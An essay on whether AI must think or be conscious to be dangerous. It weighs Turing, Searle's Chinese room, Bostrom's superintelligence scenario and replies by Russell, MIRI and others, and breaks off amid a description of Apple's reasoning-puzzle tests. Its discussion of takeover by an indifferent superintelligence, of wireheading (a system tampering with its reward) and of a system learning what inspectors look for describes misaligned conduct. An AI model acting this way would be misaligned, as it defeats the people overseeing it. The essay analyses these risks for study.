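# Does AI Have to Think to Be Dangerous? Machine Thinking, Human Dignity and AI Risk

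## The questions and the terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people need intelligence for, such as playing chess, writing software, answering questions and planning a week's work. Since the early 1950s, some of the people who know these machines best have warned that they could do enormous harm, including causing human extinction. A common reply is that computers do not really think, so they cannot plot and are no more dangerous than any other faulty equipment. Others respond that what a machine does can hurt people regardless of what goes on inside it. People who hold a *middle position* doubt that machines will suddenly race past human ability but still take the risk seriously. Some of them base their concern more on human dignity than on the number of possible victims.

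People on every side of this dispute tend to treat three questions as one: whether machines think, whether they are dangerous, and what makes any harm they do wrong. The first is about what goes on inside the machines. The second depends on what they can do, what they have access to and how much people delegate to them. Computer science cannot answer the third. These questions can have different answers. An avalanche does not think, but it can bury a village. It wrongs nobody, though a developer who knowingly built the village in its path wronged the people who live there.

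### A chess program that wins

A system's *capability* is what it can do and how reliably. For a chess program, this is how often it beats players of a given strength, which we can determine from the records of its games.

*Thinking*, in the functional sense, means forming and using internal representations to reach conclusions and plans, whether or not the system feels anything. A program playing a board game thinks in this sense if it keeps track of where the pieces stand, works out which positions could follow from each move, compares them and picks a move. A program that only looked up each move in a table would hardly qualify, even if it won just as often.

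*Understanding* is harder to define because the word has two senses. In the functional sense, a system understands when it uses information correctly in new situations. The program does this when it plays well from a position nobody has reached before, but not if it plays badly after someone adds a row to the board. In the full sense, understanding means grasping meaning from within, as people do. A player with that kind of understanding knows what losing is, and why a father might let his daughter win. The score sheets are not evidence that the program has this kind of understanding, or that it has *consciousness*, which means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the system. The human opponent feels hurt by losing, but most people would say that the program feels nothing when it wins.

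*Agency* means choosing actions over time to bring about a result. A chess program that gives up a rook now to deliver mate six moves later has agency on the board. It has none elsewhere, so it will not try to influence the arbiter or stop anyone from switching it off. People still describe it with *mental vocabulary*, words such as "believes", "wants" and "intends". Someone who says the program wants to attack the king is predicting its next moves, probably well, and need not suppose that it wants anything in the way a person does.

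The opponent has lost whether or not the program is conscious. The loss does him no real harm because the program can only output chess moves, and that limit has nothing to do with consciousness either. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) make a similar point about AlphaZero, a game-playing system from the AI company DeepMind that improved by repeatedly playing against itself. They judge that it lacks the capability and access to set off a runaway process of improvement, because it is not far ahead of people in any field that matters for this and has too little power to change the real world.

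The same vocabulary helps to sort the usual reasons for calling AI systems unintelligent. The mathematician Olle Häggström listed several in *AI risk as a global environmental problem* (2023), a talk about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Critics object that the models sometimes give stupid answers, that they only predict the next word, that they lack a model of the world, that nothing connects their symbols to the things the symbols stand for, and that they lack consciousness. Stupid answers are a matter of capability, which bears directly on danger. The lack of a model of the world would be a gap in functional thinking, and it would offer some reassurance if it made the system fail at tasks that need such a model. A lack of consciousness offers no reassurance by itself, since a system might do every task equally well without it. Häggström recommends asking whether each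 objection would also count against human intelligence. This test helps to expose bad arguments, but it does not settle whether a machine and a person who give the same answer reach it in the same way.

### Turing's game and Dijkstra's submarine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), one of the founders of computer science, asks "Can machines think?" and almost immediately replaces the question. He reasons that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, an opinion poll could settle it, which is absurd. He proposes an imitation game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before.

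One of Turing's sample questions is a chess problem with a king and rook against a bare king. After fifteen seconds, the answer comes back with a rook move that gives mate. The interrogator sees the move but learns nothing about what produced it. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, later wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that Turing had defined thinking, for the purposes of his paper, as answering questions as a human being would, and had left metaphysics aside.

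Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He thought the original question, whether machines can think, was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". His replacement is an odd way to judge danger, because it measures resemblance to a person. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very unlike what people do, and such a machine could lose the game. A machine that won would have to hide some of its strengths, for instance by making deliberate arithmetic mistakes.

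The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that by that standard nobody could be sure that any other person thinks. He observed that in practice examiners question students to find out whether they understand something or have learnt it "parrot fashion", and he imagined a machine defending the wording of its sonnet under similar questioning. Such questioning tests understanding in the functional sense. Turing did not deny that consciousness is mysterious, but he doubted that anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question. The American philosopher John Searle later argued that right answers are not enough for understanding in the full sense.

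Turing considered an objection he called "Heads in the Sand", which says that it would be dreadful if machines could think, so we should hope and believe that they cannot. He thought it too flimsy to refute and suggested that the people who felt this way needed consolation. The modern claim that AI is safe because it does not think rests on the same assumption, that machines are dangerous if they think and safe if they don't. People who make the modern claim are sure that machines cannot think, whereas those who raise Turing's objection hope so out of fear.

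Turing himself took the fear seriously. Turing (1951) said in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May that year, that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the machines subservient, perhaps by switching off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled." He compared this to the prospect of pigs or rats overtaking humanity, which nobody worries about because it seems millions of years away. He thought the new danger was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years. In another text from 1951, which Häggström quotes, Turing supposed for the sake of argument that machines could closely simulate the behaviour of the human mind. He judged that "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage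 people would have to expect the machines to take control.

These remarks express two separate worries, loss of control and humiliation. Loss of control is a danger in the ordinary sense. Humiliation could happen even if humans kept control of the machines. It would injure human pride in being the cleverest species, but whether it would also injure human dignity depends on what dignity is.

In *The threats to computing science*, a conference address in Austin, Texas, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1984) complained that the founders of the field had confused everyone about its subject. Whether machines can think, he said, is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim." A submarine can cross an ocean and sink a ship whatever verb people use for its movement, so the line appeals to people who hold that only a machine's behaviour matters. Dijkstra was not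 warning about powerful machines, though. Much of the address mocks the belief that machines do everything better and cheaper than people. His comparison settles a dispute about a word, but it leaves open whether a system forms plans, which affects what it will do next, and whether it has experiences, which affects how people ought to treat it.

### Explosion, catastrophe, extinction

The idea that machines might suddenly leave people behind goes back to a short argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion"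 that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge kept this condition when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate and soon far surpasses human ability. Good thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. He was hopeful about it, and said at the start of the paper that human survival depended on building one early.

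His definition mentions only what the machine can do, so it would fit a machine with no inner life, and doubts about consciousness do not affect the argument. The argument's weak point is the step from "could design" to "there would be". Vold and Harris describe several things that might stop the cycle of self-improvement. A machine able to improve itself might have no inclination to, each gain in intelligence might be harder to achieve than the one before, or the necessary resources might run short. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro reply to the doubt about inclination that greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, so a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to seek it. Their reply does not address how hard the improvements would be to achieve, which is what growth models of an explosion depend on.

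A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm on the scale of a society or the world. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Vold and Harris report that Bostrom separates the two by scope and severity. On his account, an existential catastrophe affects all or nearly all future generations, and it either kills people or makes life permanently and drastically worse. An asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs would do that. Nuclear war is clearly a catastrophic risk, but experts think it is rather unlikely to cause human extinction, partly because extinction would probably have to come indirectly, through many years of ruined land and scarcity.

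Lawmakers sometimes use a much lower threshold. *California SB 53* (2025), which regulates developers of the most powerful AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Another item on the list is conduct without meaningful human oversight that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Murder normally requires intent, but this wording seems to let officials compare a model's conduct with a crime without first deciding whether a model can intend anything.

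AI can also be dangerous without malice. The Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dismissed revolts by resentful robots as science fiction and saw the danger in competition for scarce resources that people need to survive. That danger still comes from a capable agent, but *gradual disempowerment* does not require one. The term refers to the slow loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces human participation in them. Someone who rejects both the idea of an intelligence explosion and the dismissal of AI risk can still take gradual disempowerment seriously.

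### Three accounts of human dignity

*Human dignity* is the equal worth every human being has simply by being human, whatever they can do. Debes (2023), in *Dignity*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the equal worth of all persons as the typical academic and legal meaning of "dignity", but qualifies it with "purportedly". The Romans mostly used the word for rank and reputation, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Human dignity in brief*, and it can still mean social standing, composure or self-respect. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, wrote in 2022 of "death with dignity", he meant the credit humanity earns by trying competently to survive even if it expects to fail, rather than a worth that everyone already has.

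The best-known philosophical account comes from Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork* of 1785 he demanded that people treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and "never as means only". The word "only" leaves room for ordinary dealings such as taking a taxi. The passenger uses the driver as a means, but does him no wrong so long as the driver has agreed to the fare and is free to refuse it. Tricking or forcing him would treat him as a mere instrument. Kant held that a person has dignity rather than a price, because nothing equivalent could replace a person. He traced this worth to the capacity of rational beings to give themselves the moral law. This makes it hard for his followers to account for the dignity of human beings who cannot reason, such as newborn babies. It also means that a rational being that is not human could, at least in principle, have dignity.

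In the Jewish and Christian account, human beings have worth because God made them in his image (Genesis 1). Because this worth comes from God, it does not depend on intelligence, and no illness, failure or crime can cancel it. On this view, a machine that outthinks everyone alive would humble people, as Turing foresaw, but would not lessen their dignity.

The legal account is more recent and requires less agreement. The United Nations proclaimed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 that all human beings are "born free and equal in dignity and rights", and its human rights covenants of 1966 derive those rights from the dignity of the person. The declaration's drafters did not say where dignity comes from, which allowed religious and secular governments to vote for the same text. *Dignity* (2017), a history edited by Debes, disputes much of the idea that the three accounts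 form one story in which theology becomes philosophy and philosophy becomes law. It also disputes that modern dignity begins with either the image of God or Kant.

Dignity has so many backers that it can end up supporting opposite conclusions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity* notes that people have drawn from it both strict prohibitions and the empowerment of the individual. In debates over assisted dying, for example, both sides appeal to dignity. The idea has a definite effect on an argument mainly when someone takes *dignity as a constraint*, the view that dignity forbids certain ways of treating people even when they would produce better totals. On this view, a surgeon may not kill a healthy person for his organs, even to save five patients. Applied to AI, such a constraint could condemn an arrangement that harms nobody in the usual sense. Suppose machines ran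 every public institution well and never had to ask anyone's consent. People who judge only by health, wealth and contentment might find little to object to, but a defender of dignity could say that the citizens had become wards of the machines.

It is less clear who would be doing the wrong. An agent seems able to treat someone as a mere instrument only if it could have recognised them as a person and did not, and such recognition may require understanding in the full sense. If it does, and machines lack that understanding, they cannot violate anyone's dignity, any more than the avalanche can. The people who built them and put them in charge would then be to blame.

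## Searle against Bostrom: can a machine without a mind be a threat?

In 1960 Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel argued in the journal *Science* about whether the computers of their day could be dangerous. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a checkers program that learned to beat him.

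Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His evidence came from checkers programs like Samuel's. They scored each possible move by adding up weighted features of the position, such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move, and adjusted the weights after reviewing records of earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat the person who had programmed them, sometimes with tactics that person had not foreseen.

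Wiener worried that, outside games, such machines might act so fast that people would understand a decision only when it was too late to reverse it. They might also carry out instructions too literally, like the magic in folktales. In "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. In Wiener's more plausible industrial example, someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and the unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener advised people to check that the goal they give a machine is what they actually want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

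Samuel replied in September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage abridged in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from occasional malfunctions, puts out only what people put into it. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them under the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion. The newspapers took an interest, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a page from 1960 on which IBM's experts assure readers that electronic brains pose no threat.

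Samuel was probably right that machines have no will of their own, but the owner of the bottle factory can still be ruined. The factory's only purpose is the one he gave it. Making bottles that nobody will buy is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, and it ruins the owner because he did not think through what would follow from his instruction. Samuel's reply has more force against another part of Wiener's article, which compares machines to slaves. Wiener wrote that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, and that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. A slave can do that because he has aims of his own, which Samuel denied that machines have.

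### The Chinese room

In 1980 John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, published the best-known defence of the idea that computers lack minds. He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he looks up the characters by their shapes and passes out the characters the book prescribes. The book is so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. He would do well in a Chinese version of Turing's imitation game without understanding any Chinese.

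Searle claimed that every computer is in this position. It sorts symbols by their form, or syntax, and has no access to their meaning, or semantics. New Savanna (2017), a blog whose author has long doubted the argument, describes what the man does as "all syntax, no semantics". The thought experiment separates the two senses of understanding. The room understands Chinese in the functional sense, because it uses the language correctly in conversations that nobody planned, but the man inside does not understand it in the full sense.

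Critics usually object that the man is only one part of the system, and that the man, the rulebook and the boxes of characters together understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand anything. His critics reply that he might then be running a process that understands Chinese even though he doesn't, much as no single brain cell understands English. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, to give its symbols some connection to the things they stand for. Searle thought the cameras would only give the man more symbols.

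Philosophers have not settled whether Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese, but its answers are the same either way. If someone asks in Chinese how to make a nerve agent, and the rulebook covers chemistry, the room's answer is as useful to a poisoner as one from a chemist who understands Chinese.

Searle later added a more radical argument, based on a distinction between two kinds of features of the world. *Observer-independent* features exist whatever anyone thinks, while *observer-relative* features depend on people's attitudes. Ned O'Gorman, a communication scholar writing in The Hedgehog Review (2014), gives mountains and molecules as examples of the first kind and money and marriage as examples of the second. If everyone died tomorrow, mountains would still exist, but banknotes would no longer be money.

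Searle held that machine computation, like money, depends on observers. Woodruff's summary, *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)*, describes his example of a computer that adds 2 and 2 and outputs 4, which means nothing until a person interprets it. In The New York Review of Books, Searle distinguished the observer-independent information in a conscious mind from the derivative information in books, computers and temperature gauges. The liquid in a thermometer rises whether or not anyone is looking, but on Searle's view it carries information about the temperature only because conscious beings can read it that way.

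This argument goes further than the Chinese room, in which Searle accepted that the computer has syntax and denied only that it has semantics. Preston, who sets out the argument to criticise it, traces it to the definition of computation in terms of 0s and 1s. People decide which voltages in a circuit count as a 0 and which as a 1, so Searle concluded that syntax "is not intrinsic to physics". He even suggested that, under some interpretation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. The standard reply is that a wall does not respond to typing. To run WordStar, it would have to change in the right way for every key someone might press, and whether it would do so depends on the wall rather than on anyone's interpretation.

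Even if Searle wins this argument too, computers are no safer. Money affects the world only through people who believe in it, but a computer can turn a motor without anyone's belief, even if its voltages count as 1s and 0s only for an observer.

### The argument of the review

In *What Your Computer Can't Know* (The New York Review of Books, 9 October 2014), Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Bostrom's main fear is a machine so good at planning and science that it pursues some goal on a global scale and treats people as raw material or competitors. The goal could be trivial. A machine whose final goal was to calculate the decimals of pi would have reason to gather as many resources as it could and remove anything that threatened to interrupt it.

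Searle took Bostrom to be predicting that intelligent computers would arrive soon and were "quite likely to rise up and destroy us all". MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, corrected him on the date. In a 2013 survey, the typical expert gave even odds that AI would be able to do most human jobs by 2050, and Bostrom thought the experts were underestimating the chance that it would take much longer. It was the next step, from human-level AI to superintelligence, that he expected to be quick. None of this affects Searle's argument, which he meant to hold for any computer at any date. It runs as follows:

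1. The threat is a superintelligent computer with a malicious motive, and people have reason to fear such a motive only if it is real.
2. Real motives require consciousness.
3. Computers are not conscious, and no program can make them so.
4. Therefore superintelligent computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves" are not a real danger.

Searle supported the claim that motives require consciousness with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To play chess, he wrote, Kasparov has to be conscious that he is playing, that he has moved a certain pawn and that a knight is threatening his queen. Deep Blue is not conscious of anything, so in Searle's view it does not literally play chess. In the same way, a superintelligent computer would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", only behaviour designed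 to look like the product of a mind.

Searle accepted that machines can kill, and could easily imagine a conscious person programming robots to slaughter every human in sight. The political theorist Peter Levine took him to mean that computers are dangerous only when people misuse them. Levine's *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* compares computers to fires and nuclear reactions, which also have no will. But fires also spread when nobody is misusing them, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

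### Malice and indifference

Most of the replies addressed the premise that the threat comes from malice. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard responded before the issue's cover date. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (2014), he wrote that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger lies in how a machine behaves and its consciousness is irrelevant. He argued that self-driving cars are dangerous enough that Google went to great lengths to make them safe, and that computers that ran the world economy and kept everyone company would be far more dangerous.

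Hibbard also listed ways for such a system to go wrong without malice. One is *wireheading*, in which a system gets its reward by tampering with the source of the reward instead of doing its job. For example, a system rewarded whenever people reported being happy could alter the people until they reported it constantly. He added that competing companies and governments would be tempted to be careless about these dangers.

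Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, explained why indifference can be enough to make a machine dangerous. He was replying to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had argued that AI was a tool and not a threat, and MIRI quotes the reply at length. Russell is concerned about a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, meaning decisions that succeed by the measure its designers chose. If the machine controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them (*k* < *n*), it will often push the others to extreme values.

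A system might control ten quantities in a chemical plant while its objective counts only output, purity and cost. The temperature of the river that cools the plant is among the seven left out. If a warmer river allows slightly more output, the system will heat the river as far as it can and kill the fish, without any hostility toward them. Wiener's bottle factory fails for the same reason, because its objective counted production but not sales. A better decision-maker makes this problem worse because it is better at finding the extremes.

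People have harmed other species in the same way. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, points out that hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without meaning to, and that people cage pigs because they like bacon. He reports that nearly all the serious literature on superintelligence rejects the idea of a robot uprising and attributes the danger to indifference.

MIRI notes that Bostrom defines superintelligence in a way that is "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In a footnote, Bostrom disagrees with Searle and says that a superintelligent machine could have real intentionality (thoughts that are genuinely about something), but that this seems irrelevant to the book's concerns. Searle's review mentions neither passage.

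In Searle's defence, many people who fear AI do picture a machine that hates them, and he gives them a reason to stop. He also argued only that if the worry is about malicious motivation, the motivation has to be real. That is plausible, but he was wrong to infer that a machine without malice poses no danger.

A defender could still say that harm without malice is just a malfunction, and that engineers know how to deal with those. In 2012 faulty trading code at the financial firm Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades in forty-five minutes and cost the firm $440 million. The error was a disaster for the company, but nobody thinks it could have ended the world.

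MIRI uses the same case to show that Bostrom's argument works only if a mistake in a machine's goals can leave its abilities intact. Most bugs make a program worse at everything, which limits the damage. A program that pursues the wrong goal and still plans well would be much harder to stop. How likely such a program is remains a good question for engineers, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the program is conscious.

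### Motives without experience

Searle's claim that real motives require consciousness is harder to judge, because it is partly about what the word "motive" means. If he is right about the word, Deep Blue did not play chess, but Kasparov still lost. MIRI imagines someone trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight that Deep Blue steers. That person would want to know which squares the knight was likely to reach, and would not care whether it met the definition of a chess player. Anyone who dislikes words such as "goal" and "belief" can describe the machine's moves without them.

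The philosopher David Chalmers had already addressed this kind of objection in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, a 2010 paper that restates Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Good had defined his machine by what it could do, and Chalmers likewise allowed "intelligence" to refer only to a system's outputs. He argued that a system whose outputs looked superintelligent would transform the world whether or not it was truly intelligent or conscious. This answers Searle's objection but not the doubts about whether machines could keep improving themselves.

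Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares make the same move in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, whether or not the thing doing it works like a human brain. They say consciousness may be part of how people do this, just as blood is part of how an arm works, but a robot arm is not defective for having no blood. Their best guess is that superintelligence would not need to be conscious, though they say their argument does not depend on this.

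This definition doesn't prove that anyone could build such a machine. But if we accept it, anyone who wants to show that computers are harmless has to argue that they will be bad at predicting and steering. The Chinese room doesn't support that claim, because Searle assumes from the start that the man in the room gives perfect answers.

Russell proposed a test for whether consciousness matters to risk in *Human Compatible* (2019), which VanRullen quotes in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025). Suppose someone analyses a program and finds that running it will destroy the human race, then learns that the program will also be conscious when it runs. Russell says this makes "absolutely no difference" to their prediction.

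He is right, but the example makes his point easy to establish, because the person has already worked out what the program will do. After that, no further fact about the program can change the forecast. In probability notation, *P*(disaster | code, conscious) = *P*(disaster | code), where "code" means everything that determines the program's behaviour.

Nobody can predict a large AI system's behaviour from its code in this way, so people have to judge from partial evidence. Consciousness could be part of that evidence if it tends to accompany certain abilities or inclinations. *P*(disaster | conscious) might then be higher or lower than *P*(disaster). Russell's test shows that consciousness adds nothing to the danger beyond its effects on behaviour, but leaves open whether it has any.

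The replies to Searle hardly depend on disputing his claim that computers are not conscious, though experts disagree about it. The neuroscientist VanRullen notes that some theories of consciousness rule it out for conventional computer hardware while others allow it, and concludes that nobody can exclude conscious AI in the near future. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thinks that today's language models are already conscious.

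Searle thought that people might someday build an artificial brain that duplicated what real brains do, much as an artificial heart pumps blood while a computer model of a heart does not. Such a brain would be conscious, and by his reasoning it could have real motives, including malicious ones. So even if he is right about everything else, his reassurance covers only computers that run programs.

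### How minds might matter after all

Hibbard quotes Searle as saying that if a machine does not have the right inner processes, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". Searle was writing about the project of building an artificial brain, and there the claim makes sense, because reproducing a mind's conversation is not enough to reproduce the mind. As a claim about danger it is plainly false, since a driverless car can run someone over without having those processes.

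A weaker version of the sentence does apply to risk, because what happens inside a system affects what it will do in untested situations. A chess program that looks up its moves in a table and one that works them out may play identically for a hundred games, but only the second will cope with a position missing from the table. Similarly, a system that behaves well because it has represented its users' interests correctly might act very differently in an unfamiliar situation from one that behaves well because it has learned what inspectors look for. People who care only about risk therefore have a reason to study these inner processes, which are thinking in the functional sense, though Searle does not regard that as real thinking.

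The writer Venkatesh Rao argues against fear of AI on different grounds in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, an essay from the time of the language model GPT-3. He accepts that AI carries the ordinary risks of technology, such as wrong diagnoses, crashed cars and trading losses in the billions, but rejects the special fear of a superintelligence with purposes of its own. He thinks this fear comes from taking traits people know from their own minds, such as intelligence and intention, and imagining "super" versions of them in a machine. In his view, these traits make sense only for something that has experiences. Nobody has shown that a language model has any, so calling one superintelligent makes no more sense to him than calling a shade of blue superintelligent.

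Rao grants that some machines might have experiences. One is an imagined robot salamander, made by replacing a salamander's brain cells one at a time with silicon parts that do the same job. Another is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, because it had a small world to act in. He denies this of GPT-3. An infant's senses present it with an actual world, from which it learns to tell itself apart, whereas text and images scraped from the internet are, he says, a junk heap that isn't about anything.

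Rao's best example is a printed bus timetable. People sometimes take a program that thinks more moves ahead than they can as evidence of a mind that is superior in general. By that standard, Rao says, the timetable thinks a thousand moves ahead and is smarter than anyone who cannot memorise it. This is a fair objection to careless extrapolation, and to the idea of a machine with scaled-up human greed and resentment.

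It is much weaker against the definition that Yudkowsky and Soares use. A timetable does not steer anything, and it stays the same if a bridge closes. A system with agency would find another route, and anyone can check whether it does so without knowing whether the system experiences anything, or what. Rao's claim that intelligence requires experience is Searle's second premise in a broader form, and the same reply applies to it.

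A reader from the forum LessWrong pressed Rao on this. Suppose researchers do train AI in robot bodies, as Rao suggests they might, and it learns to plan, invent things and recover from setbacks. The reader asked whether Rao thought that nobody would ever build it, that it would not want to crush humanity or that it would not be able to. Rao's philosophical argument does not establish any of these claims, which are about what people and machines will do. He also counts nuclear weapons, which he says can end the world, as an ordinary risk, so a person could agree with nearly everything in the essay and still regard AI as a catastrophic risk.

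VanRullen takes the most careful view of how consciousness and danger might be connected. He treats intelligence and consciousness as two separate scales and argues that the risk of extinction rises with intelligence alone. He imagines a magic wand that makes an existing AI system conscious without changing its abilities, and he sees no reason why that system should suddenly threaten humanity. His comparison of current systems to cockroaches and mice underrates them, but his argument holds at any level of ability.

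VanRullen then describes two ways consciousness might still affect the risk indirectly, the first of which would lower it. Empathy means sharing another being's feelings, which seems to require having feelings, so a conscious AI might be reluctant to hurt people for reasons an unconscious one could not have. He knows of at least two companies that hope to make AI safer by making it conscious. He claims only that this could help, and he concedes in a footnote that the main threats to humanity so far, such as nuclear weapons, have come from conscious beings. A conscious machine also need not have human feelings. If an AI felt only enjoyment at solving equations, it would have no more sympathy for people than Deep Blue has.

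The second possibility would raise the risk. Consciousness may help the brain do something useful, perhaps form concepts, reason slowly or monitor its own thoughts. If machines need consciousness for the same jobs, companies will eventually stop making progress by enlarging their current systems, and to go further they will have to build conscious ones, deliberately or by accident. The more dangerous machines would then also be conscious, although the danger would still come from their abilities. VanRullen calls this *conscious supremacy*, a term he adapts from the neuroscientist Ken Mogi.

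Conscious supremacy also offers the best way to rescue Searle's conclusion. If the most dangerous abilities require consciousness, and if computers can never be conscious, then computers will never have those abilities. The argument is valid, but Searle never defended the first premise, and it conflicts with what he says about machines that drive, fly and win at chess without being conscious. The argument also implies, and people can test, that unconscious machines will keep failing at some task important to the danger, such as long-range planning or scientific discovery. Each time a computer masters such a task, a defender of the argument has to conclude either that the task did not require consciousness or that the computer is conscious.

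### Which dangers need a mind

Some claims about AI do depend on consciousness. Only a conscious machine could hate people, in the ordinary sense of the word, or spare them out of pity. The worry that people may mistreat their machines also depends on consciousness, because nobody can be cruel to a thing that feels nothing. VanRullen suggests that a harmless AI might turn on humanity because people had failed to recognise that it was conscious and had treated it badly. The AI would have to be conscious for this treatment to be cruel, but perhaps not to retaliate, since a system that represented its owners as obstacles might act against them without having suffered.

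Bostrom's central scenario requires a machine with far more agency than any chess program has. The machine must pursue its goal for a long time and in many settings, and it must have the capability and access to succeed. When Searle says that computers have no agency, he means the kind that comes with a conscious mind. He gives no reason to think that they cannot select actions by their likely results, which Deep Blue did in chess.

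Many other dangers require neither consciousness nor much agency. Knight Capital's software simply placed orders. The killer robots that Searle could easily imagine need only a murderous programmer. Wiener feared that a machine trained on war games might recommend a policy that won on points but led to the country's destruction. This could happen even if the machine only printed recommendations and officials followed them. O'Gorman agrees with Searle that computers have no beliefs or desires, but he worries less about the machines than about people, such as these officials, who habitually treat them as if they did.

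Searle's premises are most useful for deciding who is to blame. If computers have no motives, they cannot be guilty of anything, and the responsibility for what they do falls on people, as Samuel's account of intentions also implies. Blame is simple enough to assign when someone programs a robot to kill, but harder when a learning system causes deaths with a strategy that nobody foresaw, because neither the machine nor its makers intended the result. The makers could still be guilty of recklessness if they released a system whose behaviour they knew they could not predict.

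## "The Illusion of Thinking": what tests of reasoning say about risk

Experiments can seem to offer the reassurance that Searle's argument does not. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that the leading *reasoning models*, language models that write out their working at length before they answer, failed completely once simple puzzles grew long enough. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025), critics took this as conclusive evidence that the models could not reason. The Wall Street Journal headlined its article on the study "Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon". A year later, newer models were settling famous problems in mathematics but still miscounting coffee mugs.

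### Disks and boats

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) wanted problems whose answers were not in the models' training data. They suspected that the usual mathematics tests had leaked into that data, because models did worse on the 2025 edition of an American school competition than on the 2024 edition, while human entrants did better. So they used four puzzles that can be made larger by adding pieces without changing the rules. They were testing thinking in the functional sense, meaning whether a model can keep track of a position and plan moves from it.

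In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the *n* − 1 smaller ones to the second peg, then the largest disk to the third peg, then the smaller ones on top of it. The number of moves is therefore *M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1, and since one disk takes one move, *M*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, but the moves don't get harder for someone who knows the method.

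In another puzzle, red and blue checkers in a line must swap sides. In a third, the player restacks blocks into a given order. In the fourth, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. The team ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 *tokens*, the word fragments that language models read and write. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move failed the whole attempt.

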